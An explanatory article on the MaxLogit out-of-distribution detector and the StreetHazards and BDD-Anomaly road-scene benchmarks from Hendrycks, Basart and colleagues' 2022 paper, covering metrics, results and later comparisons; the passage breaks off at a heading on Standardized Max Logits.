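# Scaling out-of-distribution detection to real-world settings: the maximum-logit detector and the StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly benchmarks

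## What problem did the paper set out to solve?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing when an input to a machine learning model is unlike the model's training data. It is part of research on safe and reliable machine learning and grew out of decades of work on anomaly and novelty detection. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers had mostly tested detectors for image models on problems much smaller and simpler than those a deployed system would face. They proposed MaxLogit, a detector that uses a classifier's largest raw output, and built new test sets, including two collections of road scenes, StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly.

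An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes. A classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard training set, has a thousand classes and no output for "none of these". Given a picture of verdigris, the green crust that forms on old copper, it returns one of the thousand names even though verdigris is not among them. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a doctoral thesis that overlaps heavily with the paper, uses verdigris as an example from ImageNet-O, a collection of images from outside the ImageNet-1K classes. A good classifier should at least give such images low confidence.

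A wrong label can do far more harm in a car or a diagnostic tool than in a photo-sorting app, and designers cannot list in advance every input the system will receive. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019), a study by another group from the month before the paper's first version, also starts from the observation that a classifier in use will eventually receive inputs it never learned to recognize.

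A warning is useful because the system can act on it, even though it does not identify the strange object. Hendrycks and colleagues name two responses, switching to a conservative fallback policy and handing over to human judgment. In Basart's more concrete examples, a robot can pass control to an operator, and a medical system can ask for a malformed input to be redone or leave the case to a doctor. Each response takes time or attention, so a detector that constantly raises the alarm is not much use even if it never misses an anomaly.

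### From logits to an alarm

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw number called a logit, which can be negative and has no fixed scale. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so class k gets exp(z_k) / Σ_i exp(z_i).

A toy classifier with three classes (cat, dog and car) turns logits of 6, 2 and 1 into probabilities of roughly 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%. It turns logits of 2, 1 and 1 into roughly 58%, 21% and 21%. The probabilities always sum to one, apart from rounding, and the classifier answers "cat" in both cases, whatever the picture shows.

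An OOD detector gives each input an anomaly score that should be higher the more unfamiliar the input looks. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the detector flags inputs that score above it. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also flags more ordinary images.

In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed what became the standard baseline, in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Their detector, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), uses the negative of the highest class probability as its anomaly score. In the toy example the two images score −0.976 and −0.58, so a threshold of −0.7 flags only the second. The method needs no retraining or extra data. It relies on the observed tendency of classifiers to be more confident on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee this, and a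 classifier can still be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image.

### How to grade a detector

The paper uses three measures, all of which treat anomalies as the positive class. A true positive is therefore an anomaly that the detector flags, and a false positive is an ordinary image that it flags by mistake.

Suppose a detector scores ten ordinary images and two anomalies. The anomalies score 8 and 6. One ordinary image scores 9, another scores 7, and the other eight score below 6.

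AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random ordinary image. Here, an anomaly can be paired with an ordinary image in 20 ways. The anomaly at 8 scores higher than nine ordinary images and the anomaly at 6 scores higher than eight, so the AUROC is 17 out of 20, or 85%. Guessing would give 50%.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at 95% recall, meaning the share of ordinary images that the detector wrongly flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalies. A lower FPR95 is better. With only two anomalies, the detector has to catch both, so the threshold must drop to 6. The detector then also flags the ordinary images that scored 9 and 7, which gives an FPR95 of 20%.

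AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on precision, the share of alarms that are real. One common way to compute it is to go down the ranking from the highest score, record the precision at each anomaly, and average those values. The two anomalies rank second and fourth, where precision is 1/2 and 2/4, so AUPR is 50%.

Now let ordinary images become a hundred times more common, with their scores spread in the same proportions.

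| Measure | 2 anomalies, 10 ordinary images | 2 anomalies, 1,000 ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 85% | 85% |
| FPR95 | 20% | 20% |
| AUPR | 50% | about 1% |

The detector ranks inputs no worse than before, but nearly all of its alarms are now false. Hendrycks and colleagues also report AUPR for this reason, since real anomalies are usually rare. AUPR depends on the share of anomalies in a dataset, so figures from datasets with different shares are not directly comparable.

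Some later papers compute FPR95 with ordinary images as the positive class. They set the threshold so that at least 95% of ordinary images pass, then report the share of anomalies that also pass. In the example, the threshold must then let through the ordinary image that scores 9. Both anomalies score lower, so they pass too, and the same detector has an FPR95 of 100% instead of 20%. This paper's FPR95 figures are therefore comparable with later ones only when both use the same definition.

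### Training on outliers

MSP uses the classifier's existing confidence. Another approach is to train the model to assign low confidence to unusual inputs. Lee and colleagues tried this in 2018 with artificial images. They used a generative network to produce examples close to the training data, and trained the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes for these images.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real data instead. Diverse images and text are available in enormous quantities, so they trained the detector against an auxiliary dataset of outliers. For a classifier, this adds a second term to the training loss. The usual term rewards the right answer on ordinary images, and the new one penalizes the model when it doesn't spread its probability evenly across the classes on outliers. They hoped the model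 would also be unsure about kinds of anomaly that were not in the auxiliary set, and in their experiments on text and images, detection of unseen anomalies improved significantly.

They also found that generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, sometimes gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. This is a problem for detectors that model the probability of the data directly and flag whatever is improbable, which might seem the more principled approach. Outlier exposure reduced the problem.

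Researchers disagreed about how well the method works on large datasets. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* reports that training against a suitable background class can help, but calls this impractical for large-scale image classification, possibly because the more kinds of object a model covers, the harder it is to find a large collection of images that contains none of them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich reported success on large-scale vision tasks, so the objection is probably more that the method is inconvenient than that it can't work.

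The 2022 paper mostly sets this line of work aside. It claims that MSP was the state of the art on small problems only among methods that use a single model, have no access to other anomalies, and do not adapt at test time. Outlier exposure violates the second condition. The paper addresses the narrower question of what an ordinary, already trained classifier's outputs alone can reveal about unfamiliar inputs.

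### The complaint about the field

Hendrycks and colleagues thought that existing tests made detectors look better than they were, because most used low-resolution images and few classes. ImageNet and Places365, a dataset of scenes, have hundreds of classes, many of them similar. A classifier may therefore split its probability among several classes even when the image is ordinary. In their conference slides, the researchers wrote that having many fine-grained classes "dilutes probability mass". MSP treats the resulting low top probability as a sign that the image is out-of-distribution. A detector could score very well on CIFAR-10 and still have this problem, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and they hardly resemble one another.

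Nearly all of the work also assumed exactly one correct class per image, but many real photographs have several, such as a street scene with a person, a bicycle and a dog. Multi-label classifiers give each class its own yes-or-no probability, and these need not sum to one. MSP requires softmax probabilities, so it does not naturally apply to these classifiers, and the authors knew of no earlier work on OOD detection for them.

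Another complaint is that most benchmarks test detectors on whole images, mixing pictures from two datasets that the detector must tell apart. Even WildDash, a collection of driving scenes, tests for anomalies with fifteen "negative images" from other domains, and the detector should mark the whole of each one as anomalous. On the road, the anomaly may be a single object in the lane, with everything around it looking normal. A car that can tell which region is unfamiliar has a better chance of handling it safely.

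The paper's last criticism is that many researchers tuned their detectors' settings on a type of anomaly that then appeared in the test. Such a test is too lenient for a detector meant to catch unforeseen anomalies. In the paper's own experiments, every test anomaly comes from a category that is new to the detector, and no settings are tuned on those anomalies.

For this reason they leave out ODIN, a 2018 detector by Liang and colleagues. ODIN divides the logits by a constant before the softmax (temperature scaling) and changes the image slightly before scoring it (input perturbation). The rule behind the exclusion seems right, but *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, a paper from another group, had just found that these two techniques performed best on large datasets. The abstract of the 2022 paper says that MaxLogit beats prior methods in every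 large-scale setting, but the comparison does not include them. Including a version of ODIN with its settings fixed in advance would have made the comparison fairer.

The two groups, who were working at the same time, did agree on the main point that results on small datasets were a poor guide to results on large ones.

### The authors and the paper's versions

The paper has eight authors. Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and Steven Basart was a doctoral student at the University of Chicago. The other four are Mantas Mazeika, Andy Zou, Joe Kwon and Mohammadreza Mostajabi. A note on the first page marks Hendrycks and Basart as equal contributors. Basart's thesis lists the road-scene benchmark and the maximum-logit detector among its contributions, which suggests that Basart had a large share in both, but the thesis uses "we" throughout,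 so it does not settle how the co-authors divided the work. Steinhardt is listed seventh, and the paper credits no particular part of the work to Steinhardt.

The problem changed between versions of the paper. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) posted the first version in November 2019 as *A Benchmark for Anomaly Segmentation*. Its main subject was anomaly segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an unfamiliar object. They did not recommend a single detector. The maximum logit appeared only in the multi-label experiments, where they presented it as derived from MSP and took its success as further support for that older baseline. For multi-class images they proposed KL matching, which compares a classifier's full set of probabilities with a typical pattern for each class. In segmentation they reported further gains from Gaussian conditional random fields, a technique specific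 to that task.

The argument had changed by December 2021. Basart's thesis from that month already reports that the maximum logit outperforms previous methods in all three settings, and it still includes KL matching alongside it in the multi-class results. The thesis refers to datasets with "hundreds of classes", and its new datasets do not yet include Species, a collection of photographs of organisms outside the roughly 22,000 classes of ImageNet-21K.

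The fourth version, dated 15 May 2022, adds Species, refers to thousands of classes, and no longer includes KL matching in the main results tables. It proposes MaxLogit as the replacement for MSP at large scale, whereas in 2019 MaxLogit had been an adaptation of MSP for one awkward case. This version appeared in the proceedings of the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In March 2026, Paper Digest, a service that ranks research papers, placed it 13th among the most influential papers of that conference.

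## How does the maximum logit detect unfamiliar images, and how well does it work?

Write z_k for the logit that a classifier gives to class k. The two anomaly scores are then:

MSP score = −max_k [exp(z_k) / Σ_i exp(z_i)]

MaxLogit score = −max_k z_k

MaxLogit skips the softmax. It needs no retraining or extra data, and its only setting is the alarm threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that it is a consistently strong baseline on large problems, and that researchers had missed this because they tested on small ones. They do not present the formula as a mathematical innovation.

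MaxLogit scores an image by its largest logit, which avoids a problem with the maximum softmax probability (MSP). When an image clearly looks like a terrier but the breed is unclear, the classifier splits the probability among several breeds. The highest probability is then low, so MSP treats an ordinary dog as an anomaly. Logits have no fixed total, so several breeds can have high logits at once.

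Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives an image of a terrier a logit of 12 for each of three similar breeds and 0 for every other class. It gives an image of an unknown object a logit of 8 for one class and 0 for the rest.

| Image | Top probability | Top logit | Log-sum-exp of all logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 0.33 | 12 | 13.10 |
| Unknown object | 0.75 | 8 | 8.29 |

MSP wrongly ranks the terrier as more unfamiliar than the object. MaxLogit ranks them correctly, scoring the terrier −12 and the object −8. But if the two images swapped logits, MaxLogit would rank them wrongly and MSP would be right. The example shows how MSP can fail on a familiar image, but experiments are needed to find out whether real unfamiliar images tend to have lower top logits.

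### What the top logit measures

The last column of the table connects the two scores. Taking the logarithm of the top probability p_max gives log p_max = z_max − log Σ_i exp(z_i), and rearranging gives:

z_max = log p_max + log Σ_i exp(z_i)

The second term on the right is the log-sum-exp, which is larger when the logits are higher overall. The two terms add up to −1.10 + 13.10 = 12 for the terrier and −0.29 + 8.29 = 8 for the unknown object.

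The negative of the log-sum-exp is the energy score, an anomaly score that Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020. MaxLogit therefore combines the confidence that MSP uses with the overall height of the logits that the energy score uses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compares the three scores through the same decomposition. With 1,000 classes, the log-sum-exp exceeds the top logit by at most log 1,000, or about 6.9, and by almost nothing when the classifier is nearly certain. MaxLogit and the energy score therefore differ mainly on images whose probability is split among classes, which the energy score rates as more familiar than MaxLogit does.

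A possible weakness of MaxLogit is that it depends on the overall level of the logits, which training controls only indirectly. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the MaxLogit score by 5 but leaves every softmax probability unchanged, and the usual training loss for a single-label classifier depends on the logits only through the softmax. A network could in principle add a different constant to each image's logits, which would ruin MaxLogit without changing any predictions. Hendrycks and colleagues write that unnormalized logits "are not affected by the number of classes", which is true of the formula but does not remove its dependence on the logits' overall level.

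### Results on ImageNet and Places365

Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on either ImageNet-1K or Places365 and compared the scores on it. The anomalous images were two kinds of random noise, computer-generated blobs, photographs of textures, and scenes from other datasets. The table gives AUROC in percent, and the means are copied from the paper.

| Anomalies | ImageNet: MSP | ImageNet: MaxLogit | ImageNet: KL matching | Places365: MSP | Places365: MaxLogit | Places365: KL matching |
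|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 | 98 | 93 | 96 | 93 |
| Rademacher noise | 89 | 98 | 93 | 89 | 93 | 100 |
| Blobs | 80 | 79 | 99 | 72 | 98 | 93 |
| Textures | 80 | 87 | 85 | 65 | 79 | 79 |
| LSUN scenes | 75 | 77 | 79 | | | |
| Places365 scenes | 79 | 83 | 79 | | | |
| Places69 scenes | | | | 61 | 64 | 65 |
| Mean | 85.2 | 87.2 | 88.7 | 76.0 | 85.8 | 85.8 |

The ImageNet mean of 85.2% for MSP looks wrong. The six MSP figures average 83.8%, so MaxLogit's gain there is probably nearer 3.5 points than 2. On CIFAR-10, MaxLogit raised the average only from 90.08% to 90.22%, which fits the claim that its advantage is hard to see on small datasets. The comparison is not a clean test of that claim, because the CIFAR-10 experiment followed an older set-up as well as using fewer classes.

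Much of the large gain on Places365 comes from the blobs, where AUROC rises by 26 points. A deployed scene classifier is much more likely to encounter images like those in Places69, which contains real scenes from categories outside Places365. On Places69, AUROC rises by 3 points and FPR95 worsens slightly, from 88% to 89%. With the ImageNet classifier, MaxLogit does worse than MSP on blobs by all three measures, with FPR95 rising from 26% to 32%.

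KL matching, the alternative from the paper's first version, builds a typical pattern for each class by averaging the softmax outputs of the held-out ordinary images that the classifier assigns to that class. A new image's anomaly score is the distance between its softmax output and the nearest pattern, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. An ordinary terrier image whose probability is split among three classes should then match a terrier pattern that is also spread out.

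KL matching leads MaxLogit in mean AUROC on ImageNet only because of the blobs. Without them, MaxLogit averages 89.0% and KL matching 86.8%. KL matching still has the better AUPR, 59.7% against 45.8%, and it leads on that measure for all three sets of photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues chose MaxLogit because the two perform similarly and KL matching needs the held-out images, though not their labels.

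Two other methods scaled badly. A detector that adds a separate confidence output to the network averaged only 31.1% AUROC on Places365, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes, kept failing with numerical errors at 1,000 classes. In an appendix, combining ODIN with MaxLogit brings AUROC on ImageNet to 88.8%, but there is no figure for ODIN alone, so the result doesn't show whether MaxLogit outperforms ODIN.

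### Species and the dispute over Vision Transformers

Testing a classifier trained on ImageNet-21K is harder, because its classes already include most things that could serve as anomalies. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided this overlap by building Species, a dataset of over 700,000 images from the nature-observation site iNaturalist, covering more than a thousand species in ten groups. They tested a convolutional network, a Vision Transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches) and an MLP-Mixer (a simpler design that also works on patches).

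| Network | Mean AUROC, MSP | Mean AUROC, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 54.6% | 63.2% |
| Vision Transformer | 53.7% | 61.9% |
| MLP-Mixer | 54.7% | 62.5% |

MaxLogit gains about eight points on each network, but the results are still poor. With MSP, six of the ten groups have an AUROC below 50% on every network, so a random anomaly from those groups usually looks more familiar than a random ordinary image. With MaxLogit, amphibians and mammals stay around or below 50%, while microorganisms exceed 80%. The paper states that MaxLogit outperforms MSP on every test set for all three networks, but in its own figures for mammals, MaxLogit lowers AUROC from 47.6% to 47.5% on the Vision Transformer and from 48.1% to 46.3% on the MLP-Mixer.

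In 2021, Stanislav Fort, Jie Ren and Balaji Lakshminarayanan reported that Vision Transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21K were very good at OOD detection. They fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, and used CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, or the other way round. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that over 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes overlap with CIFAR-10, so the pre-training data already included the supposedly unfamiliar objects. On Species, the Vision Transformer had no advantage.

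The objection is a good one. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, raised the same caveat about a Vision Transformer that did unusually well in their own ImageNet test. But we cannot tell from the Species result how much of the earlier success came from the overlap, because the Species test also raises the number of known classes from at most a hundred to roughly 11,000.

Species also has an overlap problem. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) point out in *ImageNet-OOD* that ImageNet-1K has a class for agarics, a type of mushroom, and that Species includes one, *Agaricus xanthodermus*. Every ImageNet-1K class is also in ImageNet-21K, so this undermines the guarantee that Species shares no classes with ImageNet-21K.

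Species images that contain ImageNet-1K objects may lower detection scores considerably. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) used 172 Species images, which were left after an earlier team removed every image containing an ImageNet-1K object from a sample of 400. For a strong modern classifier, the best available detector reached an AUROC of 97.4% on these images, compared with 88.4% on 10,000 uncleaned Species images. Some of the low scores in the 2022 paper are therefore probably due to the test images. The comparison between MSP and MaxLogit is less affected, because both were tested on the same images.

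### Images with several labels

For the multi-label experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 on PASCAL VOC and on COCO, two collections of everyday photographs that often show several kinds of object. The network applies the logistic sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), to each logit z to get a yes-or-no probability for each class. The anomalies came from 20 ImageNet-21K classes that neither dataset covers, including dolphins, croissants and bamboo.

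| Detector | PASCAL VOC: AUROC | PASCAL VOC: FPR95 | COCO: AUROC | COCO: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.2% | 82.3% | 70.7% | 81.8% |
| Local outlier factor | 68.4% | 84.0% | 70.2% | 78.4% |
| Average logit | 47.9% | 98.2% | 55.5% | 94.5% |
| MaxLogit | 90.9% | 35.6% | 90.3% | 40.4% |

The local outlier factor is an older general-purpose method that compares how crowded the neighborhood of an input is with the neighborhoods around it.

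These are the paper's largest gains over MSP, but the baseline is weak. To compute an MSP score, the researchers had to apply a softmax to logits from a network trained without one. A photograph of a person, a bicycle and a dog can then have three high logits but a top probability of only about a third. A more natural baseline would be the highest of the network's yes-or-no probabilities. Each of these is a sigmoid of its logit and always rises with it, so this baseline would rank images exactly as MaxLogit does. The experiment is therefore good evidence against applying a softmax to a multi-label classifier, but it doesn't show that logits contain information the classifier's own probabilities lack.

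MaxLogit is better justified in one respect when the network uses sigmoid outputs. Each sigmoid maps a logit of 0 to a probability of 50%, so the network cannot shift all its logits without changing its predicted probabilities.

### Is split probability the right explanation?

Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) tested something very close to the terrier example in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell dog breeds apart, then showed it images of very different things, such as vehicles and food. Replacing MSP with MaxLogit raised AUROC from 88.1% to 96.9%.

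In a harder test, where the known classes were more varied and the unknown ones resembled them, MaxLogit raised AUROC only from 80.1% to 83.6%. Bisgin and colleagues think AUROC is the wrong measure for this task and prefer the share of known images that a system both accepts and labels correctly. With a threshold that wrongly accepts 10% of the unknown images, MaxLogit lowered that share from 54.0% to 51.9%. MaxLogit helps most when the known classes are hard to tell apart and the anomalies are easy to tell from all of them, as expected from the argument about split probability.

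Vaze and colleagues found a second reason why the maximum logit can work. A network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer multiplies these by a set of weights to produce the logits. As they trained a small network, the features of images from known classes grew in magnitude much more than those from unknown classes. The network can reduce its loss by enlarging the features of images that it classifies well, while training on uncertain images favors smaller features. Larger features tend to give larger top logits, so in practice the overall level of the logits helps indicate whether an image is familiar, even though the loss does not fix that level.

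Softmax hides much of this because a probability cannot exceed one. With 999 other logits at 0, a top logit of 12 gives a probability of 0.994, and doubling that logit to 24 raises the probability by only about 0.006.

If logit magnitude matters, MaxLogit should also help when there are few classes, and it did in these experiments. With six known CIFAR-10 classes and the other four as anomalies, it raised AUROC from 90.1% to 93.6%. With four known classes and 50 unknown ones from CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 94.0% to 96.5%. A classifier with so few classes has little opportunity to split its probability among similar ones. The gain was smallest, from 82.7% to 83.0%, on the dataset with the most known classes (20), although the training recipe also differed there. These results make it doubtful that MaxLogit helps only at large scale.

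Better training improved detection much more than the choice of score did. On that last dataset, MSP reached 57.7% in earlier work, and most of the rise to 82.7% came from training longer on more varied images.

### Later comparisons

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built the ImageNet-OOD dataset to separate semantic shift (a new kind of object) from covariate shift (a known kind of object that looks different because of its style, blur or noise). Most test sets mix the two. ImageNet-OOD contains 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet-1K. They took the images from ImageNet-21K, which shares its collection process with ImageNet-1K, and spent 26 hours checking classes and images by hand. They then ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks.

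On OpenImage-O, an earlier test set from a different source, MaxLogit scored 87.9% and MSP scored 84.6%. On ImageNet-OOD, MaxLogit's lead shrank to 0.7 points (80.5% against 79.8%), and the best of the nine detectors reached 80.7%. The researchers suspect that incidental differences between image collections raise detectors' scores.

They also tested this sensitivity directly by counting ImageNet-R, which shows known objects in forms such as drawings and sculptures, as ordinary and ImageNet-OOD as anomalous. MSP scored 48.0% and MaxLogit 40.4%. Both tend to give a drawing of a familiar object a higher anomaly score than a photograph of a new one, and MaxLogit does so more often.

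Yang and colleagues then changed the goal to detecting every image that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not its class is new. On ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD together, MSP scored 86.9% and MaxLogit 84.1%. The two methods rank the new objects almost identically, but MaxLogit rates ordinary images that the classifier mislabels as more familiar than MSP does. This fits the terrier argument, since a classifier that gives several breeds similar scores will often pick the wrong one. Rating such an image as familiar is correct when the goal is to find new kinds of object, but it makes MaxLogit miss some of the classifier's errors when the goal is to flag them all.

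The newest comparisons do not show a consistent winner. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports mean AUROCs of 84.62% for MSP, 84.33% for MaxLogit and 84.03% for energy over five test sets, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. MaxLogit beat MSP on two of the five sets. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, MSP had the lowest FPR95 of the three on a ResNet-50 variant, energy on MobileNetV3 and MaxLogit on a Swin Transformer.

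Rozumnyi and colleagues built the hardest test by searching the ImageNet-1K validation set for images that belong to none of the thousand classes. They found 655 that annotators could confidently assign to some other class. These images had passed the original dataset's human checks, so they look much like ordinary ImageNet images. The researchers use the other definition of FPR95, the share of anomalies that the detector mistakes for ordinary images.

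MaxLogit lowered FPR95 on seven of eight networks, and the average fell from 78.4% to 73.9%. On ResNet-50, the network used in the 2022 paper's ImageNet experiments, FPR95 rose from 85.8% to 87.0%. AUROC improved on three networks, fell on four and stayed the same on ResNet-50. Energy had a slightly lower FPR95 than MaxLogit on six of the eight networks, while KL matching had a lower one only on ResNet-50.

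A better formula for computing a score from the logits may not help much with anomalies like these. *CORE* (2026) describes logit scores as the most consistent type of detector across network designs, but with a shared weakness. The last layer uses only part of the information in the features, and when an unfamiliar image produces confident logits, every score computed from them indicates that the image is familiar.

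Detectors that use the features directly did somewhat better in the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues. Variants of the Mahalanobis detector, the method that had failed numerically in the 2022 experiments, gave the lowest FPR95 on six of the eight networks. But the best pairing of network and detector still missed 64.4% of the anomalies.

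## How do StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly test for a strange object in a road scene?

A semantic segmentation network gives every pixel in a road scene a logit for each known class and labels the pixel with the highest-scoring class. A detector can use these logits to find the unfamiliar part of the scene by computing MSP or MaxLogit at each pixel, which produces a map of anomaly scores rather than one score for the whole image.

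To grade such a map, researchers need road scenes with an object the network never saw in training, and they need to know exactly which pixels belong to it. Such scenes are hard to collect because unexpected objects are rare on real roads. Hendrycks and colleagues addressed this with two datasets. StreetHazards places many kinds of object in simulated streets, while BDD-Anomaly uses real photographs but has only three kinds of anomaly. They call the pair the Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation (CAOS) benchmark.

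### Why not paste objects into photographs?

Pasting an object into a photo is an easy way to make a test image, but it leaves signs of editing. A pasted kangaroo may be lit from a different direction than the street, stand at an odd angle to the road, or have too sharp an outline. A detector can score well by responding to these flaws, which a real kangaroo would not have, rather than to the unfamiliar animal.

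Hendrycks and colleagues' main example was Fishyscapes, a benchmark from 2019. One part, Fishyscapes Static, overlays objects on street photographs from Cityscapes, a widely used driving dataset. Jung, Lee and colleagues report in *Standardized Max Logits* (2021) that the makers of Fishyscapes used various blending techniques to match the objects to the photographs. But Hendrycks and colleagues show a scene in which the light still comes from inconsistent directions.

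Leaderboard results that Jung and colleagues reproduce suggest that the worry is justified. One detector, trained on street scenes with ImageNet objects pasted in, had an average precision (a common way of computing AUPR) of 96.8% on Fishyscapes Static but 31.3% on the other part of Fishyscapes, which contains real obstacles. Pasting may not explain the whole gap, since the two parts also differ in their objects and scenes.

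Those real obstacles come from Lost and Found, a 2016 dataset of small hazards on real roads. Hendrycks and colleagues object that its images come from a single city and that methods are allowed to train on many of its 35 objects, leaving only nine that are new at test time. Its anomalies are also tiny, filling 0.11% of the image on average. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), Chan, Lis and colleagues add that the dataset contains labeling mistakes and counts children and bicycles as anomalies, although both appear in the Cityscapes training data.

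### What the two datasets contain

To build StreetHazards, Hendrycks and colleagues spent several months adapting the Unreal game engine and CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, so that they could insert a 3D object into a scene and render the whole scene again. This gives the object the same lighting as the street. The scenes vary in time of day and weather, and the 250 object models include kangaroos, refrigerators, pirate ships and bassoons. The network is trained on three simulated towns, validated on a fourth and tested on a fifth and sixth.

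The object list includes fire trucks and military trucks, although "vehicle" is one of the 12 known classes. A detector that treats a fire truck as a familiar vehicle therefore scores lower, even though that classification is defensible.

BDD-Anomaly reuses BDD100K, a collection of real driving images with 18 labeled classes. Hendrycks and colleagues chose motorcycles, trains and bicycles as the anomalies and moved all images containing any of them out of the training and validation sets. BDD100K has 10,229 bicycles, 4,296 motorcycles and only 180 trains, so the benchmark probably measures mainly how well a detector finds two-wheelers.

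| | StreetHazards | BDD-Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Simulation | Real photographs |
| Known classes | 12 | 15 |
| Anomalies | 250 object models | Motorcycles, trains, bicycles |
| Training images | 5,125 | 6,280 |
| Validation images (no anomalies) | 1,031 | 910 |
| Test images | 1,500 | 810 |

The 2019 version of BDD-Anomaly held out only motorcycles and trains and had 361 test images. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, and the name "BDD-Anomaly" in a paper may refer to either.

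### The first results

Hendrycks and colleagues compared six detectors. Five used PSPNet, a standard segmentation design, with a ResNet-101 encoder: MSP, MaxLogit, a network with an extra confidence output, the probability of the "background" class, and dropout, which runs the network several times with random units switched off and measures how much the probabilities vary. The sixth was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input and scores each pixel by the reproduction error.

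| Detector | StreetHazards: FPR95 | StreetHazards: AUROC | StreetHazards: AUPR | BDD-Anomaly: FPR95 | BDD-Anomaly: AUROC | BDD-Anomaly: AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 33.7% | 87.7% | 6.6% | 24.5% | 87.7% | 3.7% |
| Confidence output | 68.4% | 65.7% | 1.5% | 25.6% | 85.6% | 3.9% |
| Background class | 69.0% | 58.6% | 4.5% | 40.1% | 69.7% | 1.1% |
| Dropout | 79.4% | 69.9% | 7.5% | 16.6% | 90.8% | 4.3% |
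| Autoencoder | 91.7% | 66.1% | 2.2% | 74.1% | 64.0% | 0.7% |
| MaxLogit | 26.5% | 89.3% | 10.6% | 14.0% | 92.6% | 5.4% |

MaxLogit is best in every column. Dropout comes close on BDD-Anomaly but does badly on StreetHazards. The probability of the background class is a poor detector on both datasets, even though that class covers everything outside the other classes.

These results don't fit well with the paper's main explanation of why MaxLogit works, which relies on networks splitting their probability among near-identical classes, as ImageNet classifiers do with dog breeds. A network with only 12 or 15 broad classes, such as road, building and pedestrian, is unlikely to do this.

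MaxLogit's lead over MSP also depends on the network. In 2022, Galesso, Bravo and colleagues computed the same scores with Lawin, a transformer-based segmentation network. On StreetHazards, MaxLogit reached an AUPR of 21.1%, against 14.8% for MSP. On BDD-Anomaly, its AUPR was only slightly higher than MSP's (8.2% against 7.5%), and its FPR95 was worse (24.3% against 20.0%). Entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, beat both there, with an AUPR of 10.9% and an FPR95 of 17.8%.

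### Why AUPR is so low

On BDD-Anomaly, MaxLogit has a high AUROC of 92.6% but a very low AUPR of 5.4%. The two scores differ so much because almost all the pixels are normal.

An image of 720 by 1280 pixels has 921,600 pixels. If 0.83% of them, about 7,650, belong to an anomaly, a detector that catches 95% of these correctly flags about 7,300 pixels. At a false positive rate of 14%, it also flags about 128,000 normal pixels, so only about one flagged pixel in nineteen belongs to the anomaly.

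This is only an illustration. The 0.83% figure first appeared with the smaller 2019 version of the dataset, although Chan and colleagues list the same share for the 810-image version. They also count only 81.28% of the pixels as normal, because graders ignore the unlabeled remainder, which would lower the number of false pixels to about 105,000. Random guessing gives an AUPR roughly equal to the share of anomalous pixels, so 5.4% is several times better than chance. The autoencoder's 0.7% is no better than chance, although the paper says all the methods are substantially better.

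Many of the hundred thousand falsely flagged pixels are next to each other, so a system could raise fewer alarms by merging them into regions or discarding very small regions. How much this would help depends on where the falsely flagged pixels are.

### False alarms at the edges of objects

Many of MSP's false alarms lie along borders, such as the line where a car meets the road. The network splits its probability between two familiar classes there, so the top probability drops and the MSP anomaly score rises. The resulting maps show bright outlines around ordinary objects.

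Hendrycks and colleagues found the problem less severe with MaxLogit and suggested that the reason is a "hand-off" between classes. Suppose a pixel well inside the road has a logit of 10 for road and 2 for car. At the border, the road logit falls to 9 and the car logit rises to 9.

| Pixel | Top probability | Top logit |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the road | almost 1.00 | 10 |
| At the border | 0.50 | 9 |

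The probability halves, but the top logit barely changes, because one class's logit rises as the other's falls. If both logits had dropped to 4 at the border, MaxLogit would have raised a false alarm too. The researchers offer this rise and fall as a potential explanation and support it with example images, though MaxLogit still marks many borders in them.

### Standardized Max Logits

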